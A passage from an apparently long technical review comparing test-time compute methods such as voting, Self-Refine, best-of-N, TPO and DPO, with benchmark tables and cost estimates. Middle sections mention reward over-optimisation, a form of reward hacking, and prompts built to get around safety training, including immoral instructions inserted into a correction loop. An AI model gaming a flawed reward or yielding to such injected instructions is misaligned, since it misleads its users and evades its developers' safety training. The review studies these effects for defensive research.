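| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 1,374 | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

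In five of the six rows, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single greedy chain but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. It lost to voting because the extra tokens made voting more accurate but didn't improve Self-Refine.

Ordinary Reflexion was among the better methods on the smallest model, but only because it never retried. The model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so Reflexion used little more computation than one chain. The 3-billion-weight model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. The final score alone doesn't show this difference.

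### Judging and counting the same eight samples

Best-of-8 allowed a more direct comparison. In one condition, the model read its eight solutions and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct. In the other, a program counted the solutions' final answers. Both conditions used the same solutions, so differences in sampling could not affect the result.

| Model and test | Model chooses | Program counts | Difference, with 95% interval |
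|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Counting was clearly better for the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest model chose the first solution about three quarters of the time, so part of its problem was a bias toward the first option.

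The gap closed mainly because the larger model chose the majority answer more often. On MATH-500, the model's choice differed from the majority on 55 of the 150 questions at 1.5 billion parameters and on 24 at 7 billion. Where they differed and one of them was right, the 7-billion-parameter model was right in only a third of cases. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat majority voting. Mirzaei found no trend toward that threshold, though there were too few disagreements at 7 billion parameters to say much about larger models.

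### How far these results apply

The study has one author and tested models that are small by current standards, with weights stored at 8 bits. Each method that uses random sampling ran only once, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between sampling runs. Mirzaei warns that the intervals may overstate significance.

Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The abstract and results report ten significant losses in 36 comparisons, but some later passages give six losses and others give 28 comparisons. The lower figures match the tests on the two smaller models, so these passages were probably written before the tests on the largest one.

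A limit of 1,024 tokens per call affected the MATH-500 results by cutting off some solutions before the final answer, which counted as errors. This hurts a single attempt more than a vote, because a vote can succeed even if some of its chains don't finish. Mirzaei repeated the analysis for the 7-billion-weight model on the 109 questions that every method finished. Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-8 was 2.7 points better than voting at equal token use. These questions are easier than the rest, so the second analysis isn't clearly better than the first, but the finding that no method beats voting depends partly on the token limit.

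Counting only the tokens written favours methods that reread a lot of text. Best-of-8 read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Including the tokens it read increased best-of-8's loss on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-weight model from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Mirzaei could not make the same calculation for Self-Refine because the intermediate prompts had not been saved.

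The results also apply only to math problems with a single correct answer, where a critique can change the score only by making the answer right or wrong, and where voting is possible. On essays, where ordinary voting isn't possible, Self-Refine might well do better than choosing one of several drafts at random, but this study did not test that. The question is also still open for reasoning tasks. Mirzaei cites a 2025 paper in which Sharma and colleagues claim that a sequential method with weighted votes beats parallel voting with the same compute.

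### How long the user has to wait

Two methods that write the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Separate samples can run simultaneously, whereas a revision can't start until its critique is finished. If each sample runs at $s$ tokens per second, the waiting times are roughly

$$T_{\text{vote}} = \frac{\max_i L_i}{s}, \qquad T_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\sum_j L_j}{s}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of sample $i$ in the vote and $L_j$ the length of the $j$th draft, critique or revision in the loop. At 50 tokens per second, five answers of 300 tokens take 6 seconds in parallel. The loop of seven calls, which writes the same 1,500 tokens, takes 30 seconds.

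One long chain can delay the vote. If the five chains have 200, 250, 300, 350 and 900 tokens, the last one finishes after 18 seconds, although the average chain takes 8. The program doesn't have to wait for the fifth chain if three of the first four agree, because the fifth can't change the winner.

The formula for voting also assumes that the samples don't slow one another down. To write a token, a computer has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can use them for several samples at once. This is called batching, and it makes generating 32 samples together much faster than generating them one after another. But the samples still share the machine's computing power and memory.

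Mirzaei's measurements show how much this can matter on limited hardware, here a 32-core processor without a graphics card. The smallest model wrote 57.8 tokens per second for one request and about 300 in total for 32 simultaneous requests, so each of the 32 ran at about a sixth of full speed. At these rates, one 300-token answer would take about 5 seconds, and 32 such answers would take about 32 seconds if generated together or 166 seconds if generated one after another.

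Self-Refine uses 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question, which would take about 31 seconds on this machine with nothing else running. The machine could complete a 32-sample vote in almost the same time. The vote would use more than five times as many tokens and occupy the whole machine, so this comparison favours voting only if the machine would otherwise be idle. On a busy server, the extra samples would delay other people's requests or have to wait for them.

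Reading the prompt adds some delay to each call in a loop, but less per token than writing does, because the computer can process many prompt tokens at once. Caching reduces this delay further. The larger delay comes from running the calls one after another. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, the best setting for easy questions was 128 answers in sequence, which would take about 128 times as long as one answer. Splitting them into sixteen parallel series of eight would take only about eight times as long as one answer, if the hardware could run every series at full speed.

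### Stopping when the result is clear

Voting over a fixed number of samples wastes tokens on easy questions. If the first ten samples all give the same answer, another 30 are very unlikely to change the result. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) therefore checked the vote after every sample and stopped once the leading answer would probably stay ahead.

Their rule uses only the numbers of votes for the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $p$ is the leader's true share of the samples that give one of these two answers, and every value of $p$ was equally likely beforehand, then the chance that the leader really is more common is

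$$\Pr\!\left(p > \tfrac12\right) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}$$

Sampling stops when the estimated probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one exceeds 95%. Three votes to none gives 94% and four to none gives 97%, so four matching answers are enough. If one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes to one. A tie at four votes each gives 50%, so sampling continues. On most tasks, the limit is 40 samples.

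Across 17 datasets and three models, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed 21.7. The method saved the most on true-or-false logic expressions, where it used 7.9 times fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. The rule takes 0.03 milliseconds to calculate, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to generate a sample.

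Stopping early saves tokens but can make the wait longer. Ten samples drawn in sequence take about ten times as long as one, while 40 drawn in parallel could take little longer than one, given enough hardware. Drawing samples in batches of four is a compromise. Easy questions would often finish after the first batch, and harder ones would need more. Whether samples are drawn singly or in batches, four matching wrong answers end the sampling as quickly as four right ones.

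DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, can also stop individual chains before they finish. For each question, the model first writes 16 complete chains. The program scores each chain by the model's lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. It then sets a threshold that either the best 10% or the best 90% of these chains would pass. When a later chain falls below the threshold, the program stops it, which saves the rest of that chain's tokens. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the confidence-weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

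The table compares this with a plain vote over 512 chains. The cautious setting uses a threshold that 90% of the first chains would pass, and the strict setting uses one that 10% would pass. Token counts are totals for the whole test.

| Model and mathematics competition | Plain vote | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 323 million tokens, 97.1% | 142 million, 97.0% | 49 million, 97.9% |
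| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 409 million, 92.8% | 278 million, 93.0% | 97 million, 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 449 million, 69.8% | 343 million, 70.0% | 160 million, 77.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 217 million, 93.3% | 137 million, 93.3% | 96 million, 92.4% |

Across twelve combinations of model and competition, the cautious setting saved 19% to 59% of the tokens and the strict setting saved 44% to 85%. The strict setting lowered accuracy in three combinations, by at most 0.9 points, and its largest gain was 7.8 points.

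Even with the savings from the strict setting, GPT-OSS-120B used about 1.6 million tokens per AIME problem, roughly as many as 78 ordinary chains. The first 16 chains always run to the end, so the method saves no tokens on votes of 16 or fewer chains. It also needs token probabilities, which not every paid service provides.

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes other ways to save tokens. Some methods have the model rank questions by difficulty and give the harder ones more samples. Others run samples in parallel and stop those that a reward model scores low. With a fixed budget, one can also draw either a few samples from a large model or many from a small one. The survey cites evidence that larger models did better on programming tasks and smaller ones on mathematics.

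The gates that Yang and colleagues tested save more on easy questions because they can skip the vote. The reported saving of 36% to 79% counts the greedy answer as one of the five votes, but the accuracy figures came from votes with five newly sampled answers. Counting all five in addition to the greedy answer reduces the saving to between 25% and 79%. A gate also makes the user wait longer on hard questions, because the greedy answer must finish before the vote starts.

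## When do these methods match or beat further preference training?

Plain voting can't replace preference training on tasks that have no final answer to count. Best-of-N with a reward model is a closer alternative because it can use the same scores as RLHF.

### Selecting by score and training on score

According to the formula that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the price of moving away from the starting model. A variant called soft best-of-N applies the same factor to a sample. The program draws $N$ answers to a prompt $x$ and then picks answer $y_i$ at random, with probability

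$$\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(r(x,y_j)/\beta\big)}$$

*Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that as $N$ grows without limit, the probability that soft best-of-N gives each answer approaches that answer's probability under the ideal RLHF model with the same $\beta$. A large sample contains each answer about as often as the starting model gives it, so weighting the sample by $\exp(r/\beta)$ approximates the RLHF model's probabilities. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and accurate.

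Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained model gives B 45% of the time. Ordinary best-of-N always takes the top score, so it returns B whenever B is among the samples:

| Samples | Soft best-of-N returns B | Ordinary best-of-N returns B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 34% |
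| 16 | 39% | 81% |
| No limit | 45% | 100% |

Ordinary best-of-N therefore only approximates what training is meant to produce. It passes the 45% mark at six samples and rises further with more. But $N$ works much like $\beta$. A small $N$ keeps the output close to the starting model, as a high $\beta$ does in training, because best-of-N can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was under that model.

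The proof also concerns an ideal that real training only approximates. A trained model has to generalise from its training prompts to new ones, whereas best-of-N scores answers to the user's own question. But the trained model needs to generate only one answer per question.

### When the reward model is wrong

If the reward model is inaccurate, best-of-N and training both favour the answers it overrates. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are bad, but the reward model scores them above the others. Best-of-N then returns a bad answer whenever the samples include one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Training on these scores can be just as harmful. If the bad answers score 5 points above the rest, the ideal trained model with $\beta = 1$ gives them 60% of the time. This is reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which pursuing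 a higher score eventually makes the answers worse.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, calculate how many samples are worth taking. They measure the reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, by how often it picks the wrong one of two typical answers. They measure quality by the win rate $R$, the share of comparisons won against the starting model. For any target policy $\pi^*$ that one might hope to match, the shortfall of best-of-N is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, at most

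$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}) \;\lesssim\; N\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $N\varepsilon$ covers misjudged answers, which best-of-N can make up to $N$ times as common. The term $\mathcal{E}_N$ measures how much the target relies on answers that it gives more than $N$ times as often as the starting model does. If the target chooses at random from the best 5% of answers, it gives each of them 20 times as often as the starting model. $\mathcal{E}_N$ is then zero once $N$ reaches 20, so further samples only increase $N\varepsilon$.

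They also prove that no other method that only samples from the starting model and queries the reward model can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall. With a well-chosen $N$, best-of-N is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. A 2025 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues, including Block, had found best-of-N suboptimal and recommended a more complicated method. The results are compatible because the earlier paper measured average true reward, which depends on how good or bad each answer is and not only on which answer is better.

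A model that gives one disastrous answer in 100 loses at most one percentage point of win rate, so best-of-N can be optimal by that measure and still be dangerous. The theorem covers only methods that leave the starting model unchanged, so it doesn't compare best-of-N with training. Choosing $N$ well also requires some measure of quality other than the reward model's own scores.

As a safeguard, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction $1/M$ of the samples instead of taking the top one. With $M = 20$ and 200 samples, the program picks one of the top ten. In the example where 1% of answers are overrated, this returns a bad answer about 20% of the time however many samples the program draws, whereas the rate for ordinary best-of-N approaches 100% as $N$ grows. Someone still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the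 usual choice where a large $N$ is not needed.

### A direct comparison with DPO

In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same reward model both for training and while answering. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For the trained version, they sampled five answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on about 64,000 of these pairs with DPO.

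Test-time preference optimisation, or TPO, leaves the weights alone and works on one question at a time:

1. The model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The model reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and explains why one is better than the other.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores these too.
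5. The program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers so far and goes back to step 2. After two rounds, it returns the answer with the highest score.

The loop resembles Self-Refine but uses outside scores to choose which answers the model compares and which one the user gets. In one example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. The model criticises the worse answer as too simple and praises the better one for describing several methods. It then recommends adding more examples and the limits of each method, and the next answers include both.

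The table compares the results. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. A language model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. The last row is Meta's own preference-trained version of Llama.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
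|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| After DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| TPO, two rounds of five answers | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| TPO, five rounds of 20 answers | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |

With two rounds, TPO beat DPO on every test, including by 19 points on Arena-Hard. With a different reward model, it scored 70.5 on Arena-Hard. But its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 17 points to less than one after adjusting for length, which suggests that the judge often preferred TPO's answers because they were longer. The Arena-Hard scores aren't adjusted for length, so length may explain part of that lead too. Length doesn't explain the 8-point lead on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong.

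Li and colleagues also report two tests, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, scored by the average reward from the reward model that guided the loop. On HH-RLHF, the starting model scored −4.1, DPO −2.8 and TPO −0.6. TPO searches for answers that this reward model scores highly, so a high score is weak evidence that people would like them. TPO's score of 0.1 on the same test when the other reward model guided it is more reassuring, though two reward models can share a bias.

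The DPO model also had only one attempt per question, while TPO wrote 15 answers, two comparisons and two sets of instructions. A stricter test would also give the DPO model 15 attempts and return the one with the highest reward. But part of TPO's gain does seem to come from revision, since GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers to the best of 30 ordinary samples in 65.2% of comparisons, and to the best of 60 in 57.5%.

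TPO can be used on top of preference training. It raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 59.0 to 69.5 on Arena-Hard, almost the same score as it reached when starting from the model without preference training. The earlier training still helped on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, where the Instruct model scored 39.1 and the other model scored 33.0. Mistral-Small, a preference-trained model with 22 billion parameters, rose from 53.8 to 72.2 on Arena-Hard.

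The TPO loop failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose reward scores fell from round to round. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at following instructions before it can use the critiques. They suggest that fine-tuning small models for this task might help, but that would bring back some of the training TPO is meant to avoid.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) includes another comparison with DPO, using a model that compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. Scores can't represent every set of preferences. Suppose a third of readers rank three summaries A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever summary gets the highest score, most readers prefer another.

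Hosseini and colleagues' method compares every pair among 64 samples, making 2,016 comparisons. It then draws one sample at random, with the probabilities set so that no sample would beat the draw more than half the time. On a summarising task, it raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, close to the result for a DPO version of the same model. The test used only 100 prompts and a language model as judge, so a difference of several points could be chance. They did not compare the method with DPO on their other two datasets because the DPO model had been trained on them. The summarising test may have been harder for the DPO model than a task it had been trained on.

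### How many questions pay for a training run?

Li and colleagues estimate that the DPO run took about 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is a quadrillion arithmetic operations. TPO took about 9.3 PFLOPs per question, which they describe as less than 0.01% of the computation used for training, though the two figures give 0.013%. More importantly, this compares the computation for one question with that of a training run that doesn't have to be repeated for later questions.

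Dividing 72,840 by 9.3 gives a break-even point of about 7,800 questions. The trained model also uses computation to answer, so the general formula is

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{loop}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training, and $c_{\text{loop}}$ and $c_{\text{trained}}$ are the costs of one answer with the loop and with the trained model. If an ordinary answer costs about a fifteenth as much as the loop, or 0.6 PFLOPs, then training saves 8.7 PFLOPs per question and pays for itself after about 8,400 questions. The totals in PFLOPs are:

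| Questions | TPO | DPO, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 72,841 |
| 1,000 | 9,300 | 73,440 |
| 8,400 | 78,120 | 77,880 |
| 100,000 | 930,000 | 132,840 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,300,000 | 672,840 |

Training a DPO model and using it to answer a single question takes almost 8,000 times as much compute as answering with TPO. For a million questions, TPO takes about 14 times as much compute as DPO. In a service that receives 100 questions a minute, TPO's total compute would overtake DPO's in less than an hour and a half.

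These figures are rough. The training estimate seems to leave out the computation needed to generate the training data, which consists of five answers to each of 64,000 prompts. A model of this size performs about 140 billion operations per token, so at 500 tokens per answer, generating the data would add about 22,000 PFLOPs and move the break-even point to about 11,000 questions. The estimates for both methods also assume texts of the maximum length, and shorter texts would require less computation.

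A test-time method that uses less compute per question keeps its advantage over training for more questions. Best-of-5 uses about 3 PFLOPs per question at these rates, ignoring the smaller reward model, so training would use less compute in total only after about 30,000 questions. Comparing compute alone also assumes that the answers are equally good. If TPO's lead on MATH-500 reflects better answers in general, some users would keep using it well past the point where training takes less compute.

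### Toxicity and bias

Researchers have also improved toxic or biased answers without a reward model by telling the model what to avoid, a method they call moral self-correction. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested it over five rounds on Mistral-7B and two other models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In one condition, they repeated a general instruction, such as not to rely on stereotypes. In another, a larger DeepSeek model commented on each answer.

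The bias questions came from BBQ, a test that describes people from different social groups and then asks, for instance, which of them did something wrong. The researchers used only questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that it is unknown. The toxicity test asks the model to continue a text without offensive language. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, with the bias figures averaged over 11 categories:

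| Method | Unbiased answers | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.9% | 0.053 |
| General instruction | 95.0% | 0.043 |
| General instruction and chain of thought | 98.9% | 0.043 |
| Comments from the larger model | 99.2% | 0.022 |

Bias fell substantially, especially for age, where unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with the instruction alone. But a model that answered "unknown" to everything would score 100% on these questions, so a high score could reflect excessive caution rather than fairness. The general instruction lowered toxicity by about a fifth, and the comments more than halved it.

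In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the instruction for up to ten rounds, mainly with Zephyr-7B. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. Performance on the bias questions reached its best level after one round and stayed there. In reasoning tasks, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that repeated reviews often lowered accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that the instruction already specifies what to change, as in Constitutional AI.

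To explain the levelling off, the paper uses a simple classifier, trained to recognise toxicity, to measure how toxic the text appeared in the model's internal activity. With each instruction, this internal signal moved away from toxicity and the model's answers became less varied, until neither changed much. The change in the signal between two rounds predicted with 83% accuracy whether the answers had become more or less varied. This correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

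Answers can stop changing and still be unsafe, so convergence doesn't guarantee safety. Immoral instructions inserted in rounds 2, 5 and 8 immediately made the internal signal more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. A loop is therefore a weak safeguard if a hostile user can add instructions.

There is also evidence that models improve their answers without recognising the improvement. Liu, Qi and colleagues showed Mistral-7B two of its own answers from the same series of corrections and asked which was less toxic. The corrections had reduced toxicity more often than the model correctly picked the less toxic answer. On four of six kinds of bias, the model was also worse at identifying the stereotyped group with the correction dialogue in its prompt than without it.

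They conclude that moral self-correction is not innate and probably relies on superficial associations between words. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a model with an innate ability to correct itself could also tell better answers from worse ones. Users may not care whether the ability is innate, as long as the final answer is better. But the finding is a reason not to let such a model decide when to stop revising or which version to keep. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that if the ability is superficial, only fine-tuning for each task can improve it.

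### Safety methods on top of training

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) starts from models that already have safety training. Its method adjusts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model, without changing the words themselves or the model's weights. If OpenAI's moderation service gives an answer a harm score above 0.1, the program adds small random changes to the embeddings and generates new answers. It uses their scores to estimate which direction lowers the harm score, moves the embeddings that way and tries again, up to ten times.

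On 2,000 prompts designed to get around safety training, the moderation service flagged 218 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before the procedure and none after it. It still flagged 85 with the best of three other test-time defences. The number of flagged answers also fell to zero for three other models, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma-3-1B. These results partly follow from the method's design, because the procedure tries to lower the moderation service's scores and the same service judged the final answers. For prompts that needed it, the procedure took an average of 12 seconds with Llama and 28 with Qwen3-14B.

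Saglam and Kalogerias compared the method with other test-time defences, not with further training. They write that it amplifies existing safety training and "does not fully substitute for it". This is consistent with the weaker result for Gemma, which they suspect had limited safety training.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) also combine test-time selection with training. In deliberative alignment, a stronger teacher model reasons about requests using written safety policies, and a weaker student model learns to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the policies. They tried 42 combinations of teacher and student. Many requests that a student answered unsafely in one sample received safe answers in more than half of eight samples, so selecting among samples could still help.

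To choose among the eight answers, they compare the trained student's internal state at the end of each answer with the original model's state after reading the same text. They return the answer for which the two states differ most, because they found that unsafe answers tend to come from behaviour left over from before the training. On three tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on average. For students that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%.

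Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident instead raised the success rate of attacks by 46% to 87%. Even the successful method lowered performance by 8% on grade-school mathematics and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Both papers support adding a test-time method to a safety-trained model, but neither shows that it could replace the training.

### What favours each approach

Training suits stable preferences that apply to many questions, and uses where people can't wait for several rounds of refinement. If a company receives 5,000 questions a week and changes its standard every week, a training run like the one in the DPO comparison would not break even before the standard changed again. The run would also fall short if 1,000 customers each wanted a different style and asked 500 questions. The total of 500,000 questions is far above the break-even point, but each customer's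 model would answer only 500.

TPO is harder to adapt than this suggests, because a new preference requires a new reward model unless the existing one happens to fit. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter reward model should still take less compute than retraining a 70-billion-parameter assistant. Self-Refine avoids this retraining because its standard for judging answers is written in the prompt.

Someone who uses a model through a paid service usually can't change its weights, so a method that works without training may be the only option. Best-of-N and TPO need only the model's text and a separate reward model. Saglam and Kalogerias's method and Pathmanathan and Huang's method both need access to the model's internals, so they work only where training would also be possible.

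People can compare answers for a training set, but not 15 answers to every question while a user waits. If careful human judgment is the only reliable standard, it can shape the answers only through training or through a reward model that imitates it. A poor reward model harms both preference training and test-time methods, but test-time methods are easier to correct because one can reduce $N$ or replace the reward model without undoing a change in the weights.

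When a program can check each answer during use, as with code that has tests, drawing more samples carries little risk of over-optimisation, provided the tests are thorough. If correct answers are available only for old questions, they are mainly useful for training. Hosseini and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is still necessary when the starting model almost never produces a good answer, though ordinary preference training also struggles in that case if all its examples come from that model.

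### Training a model for the way it will be sampled

A developer who plans to draw several samples per question can train the model for that. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes each answer separately, which wastes effort, as Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Compute Aligned Training*. If a model solves a problem half the time, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a correct solution, yet fine-tuning keeps pushing the success rate of each attempt towards 100%. With voting, a correct answer that has 35% of the votes wins easily if no other answer has more than 10%.

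Their method multiplies the training signal from each example by a weight that depends on how much a better single answer would improve the final result. Let $p$ be the model's present chance of giving the correct answer. If success means at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts, the weight in supervised fine-tuning is

$$w = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With 16 attempts, the weight is 0.93 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 0.40 at 10%, and 0.0002 at 50%, so training concentrates on hard problems. For voting, the weight is largest when the correct answer has close to the number of votes it needs, and it shrinks once that answer has a safe lead.

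Ousherovitch and Tewari compared ordinary fine-tuning with training for 64 attempts, using Mistral-7B on MATH. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 15.8% of the problems with one attempt and 59.8% with at least one of 64. After training for 64 attempts, it solved 13.5% and 67.6%. A developer who trains a model this way and then uses it for single answers would lose accuracy.

The gains for voting were smaller. A model trained to vote over 16 samples scored 25.9% when tested that way, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

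They also derive a weight for best-of-N in reinforcement learning, $N q^{N-1}$, where $q$ is the chance that another sample would score lower. With 16 samples, a median answer has a weight of 0.0005, and one that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of 13.8. This weighting is sensible if the scores are accurate, but with a learned reward model it would concentrate training on the highest-scoring answers, which are also the most likely to be overrated.

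## How much survives when the behaviour is trained in?

When Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a model to do well across many samples, its single answers got worse. Internalisation has the opposite aim of keeping the gains from the vote or the critique loop in a single answer. It may succeed only partly. The model's first answers may improve while it gets no better at correcting wrong ones, and a later vote may add less because the samples have become more alike. Even with SCoRe, which trained a model to correct itself, most of the gain came from better first attempts.

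### How much of a vote fits into one answer

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained models on their own votes with a form of self-distillation called CANON. For each question, the model writes 32 solutions, and a program finds the most common answer. From the solutions with that answer, the program picks the one with the highest average token log-probability. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is given this solution as extra context, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on all 32 solutions.

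CANON gives a signal at every token, including in solutions that reached a different answer, whereas TTRL rewards only final answers. CANON also needs only one round of sampling.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that is not a reasoning model. For each row, the researchers trained it on the questions of that test, without their answers:

| Test | One sample | Vote of 32 | At least one of 32 right |
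|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 66.0% → 76.5% | 83.1% → 85.5% | 85.5% → 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 44.6% | 56.7% → 60.0% | 56.7% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.1% → 35.8% | 43.3% → 46.7% | 46.7% → 63.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% → 54.6% | 62.1% → 64.7% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | 89.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 95.2% | 97.2% → 96.8% |

On AMC, training closed about 60% of the gap between the accuracy of a single sample and that of the original model's vote. This took 1.2 hours on a GPU, while TTRL took 8.1 hours to reach 70.3%. After training, voting still added 9 points on AMC, compared with 17 before, and between 4 and 15 points on the other tests.

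Most of the benefit came from the reasoning in the chosen solution. When the teacher saw only the most common answer, accuracy on AMC reached 69.5%. Showing it a solution to a different problem worked about as well, at 69.9%, so these smaller gains may have come partly from seeing any worked solution. With a verified correct solution, the student reached 76.9%, hardly better than with the solution chosen by vote. On GPQA, the verified solution did better, at 62.5% compared with 54.6% for the one chosen by vote.

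Gkountouras and colleagues also trained the model on 339 other mathematics problems and tested it on new questions from AIME 2024. Single-sample accuracy rose from 32.5% to 41.7%, but the vote's accuracy fell below its original 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so a fall of one or two problems could be chance.

### Can training on votes do more than sharpen?

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 45% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%. Training on the answer that wins the vote can push the 45% towards 100% without teaching the model anything new. This effect, called sharpening, can make single answers as accurate as the original vote, but it can't help on questions where the vote was wrong.

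Gkountouras and colleagues argue that CANON does more. The accuracy of the vote rose on four of the five tests, but the gain was only two problems on AMC and one on each AIME. On AMC, the original model had failed 12 problems in all 32 attempts, and after training it solved four of them at least once. When the researchers drew 64 new samples per problem, the trained model had a higher pass@k than the original for every value of $k$.

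The limit of 4,608 tokens may explain some of the newly solved problems. On AIME 2024, the original model's vote and its pass@32 were both 56.7%, so the right answer won the vote on every problem that the model solved at least once. This is more likely if many of its other attempts reached the limit before giving an answer than if they ended in competing answers. In that case, a model that learned to finish sooner could solve new problems without learning any new mathematics.

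To see where the gains came from, the researchers combined 1,493 results on individual questions from three models and grouped them by the original vote:

| Original vote | Results | Change in accuracy of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half of the samples | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

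The training helped most where the model already favoured the right answer but often failed to give it. It did harm where the model was confidently wrong, but such questions were rare. They may be more common with reasoning models, which Althoubi found were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. CANON's tests did not include long reasoning, which the researchers switched off in models that offered it.

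### Why more samples don't correct a wrong majority

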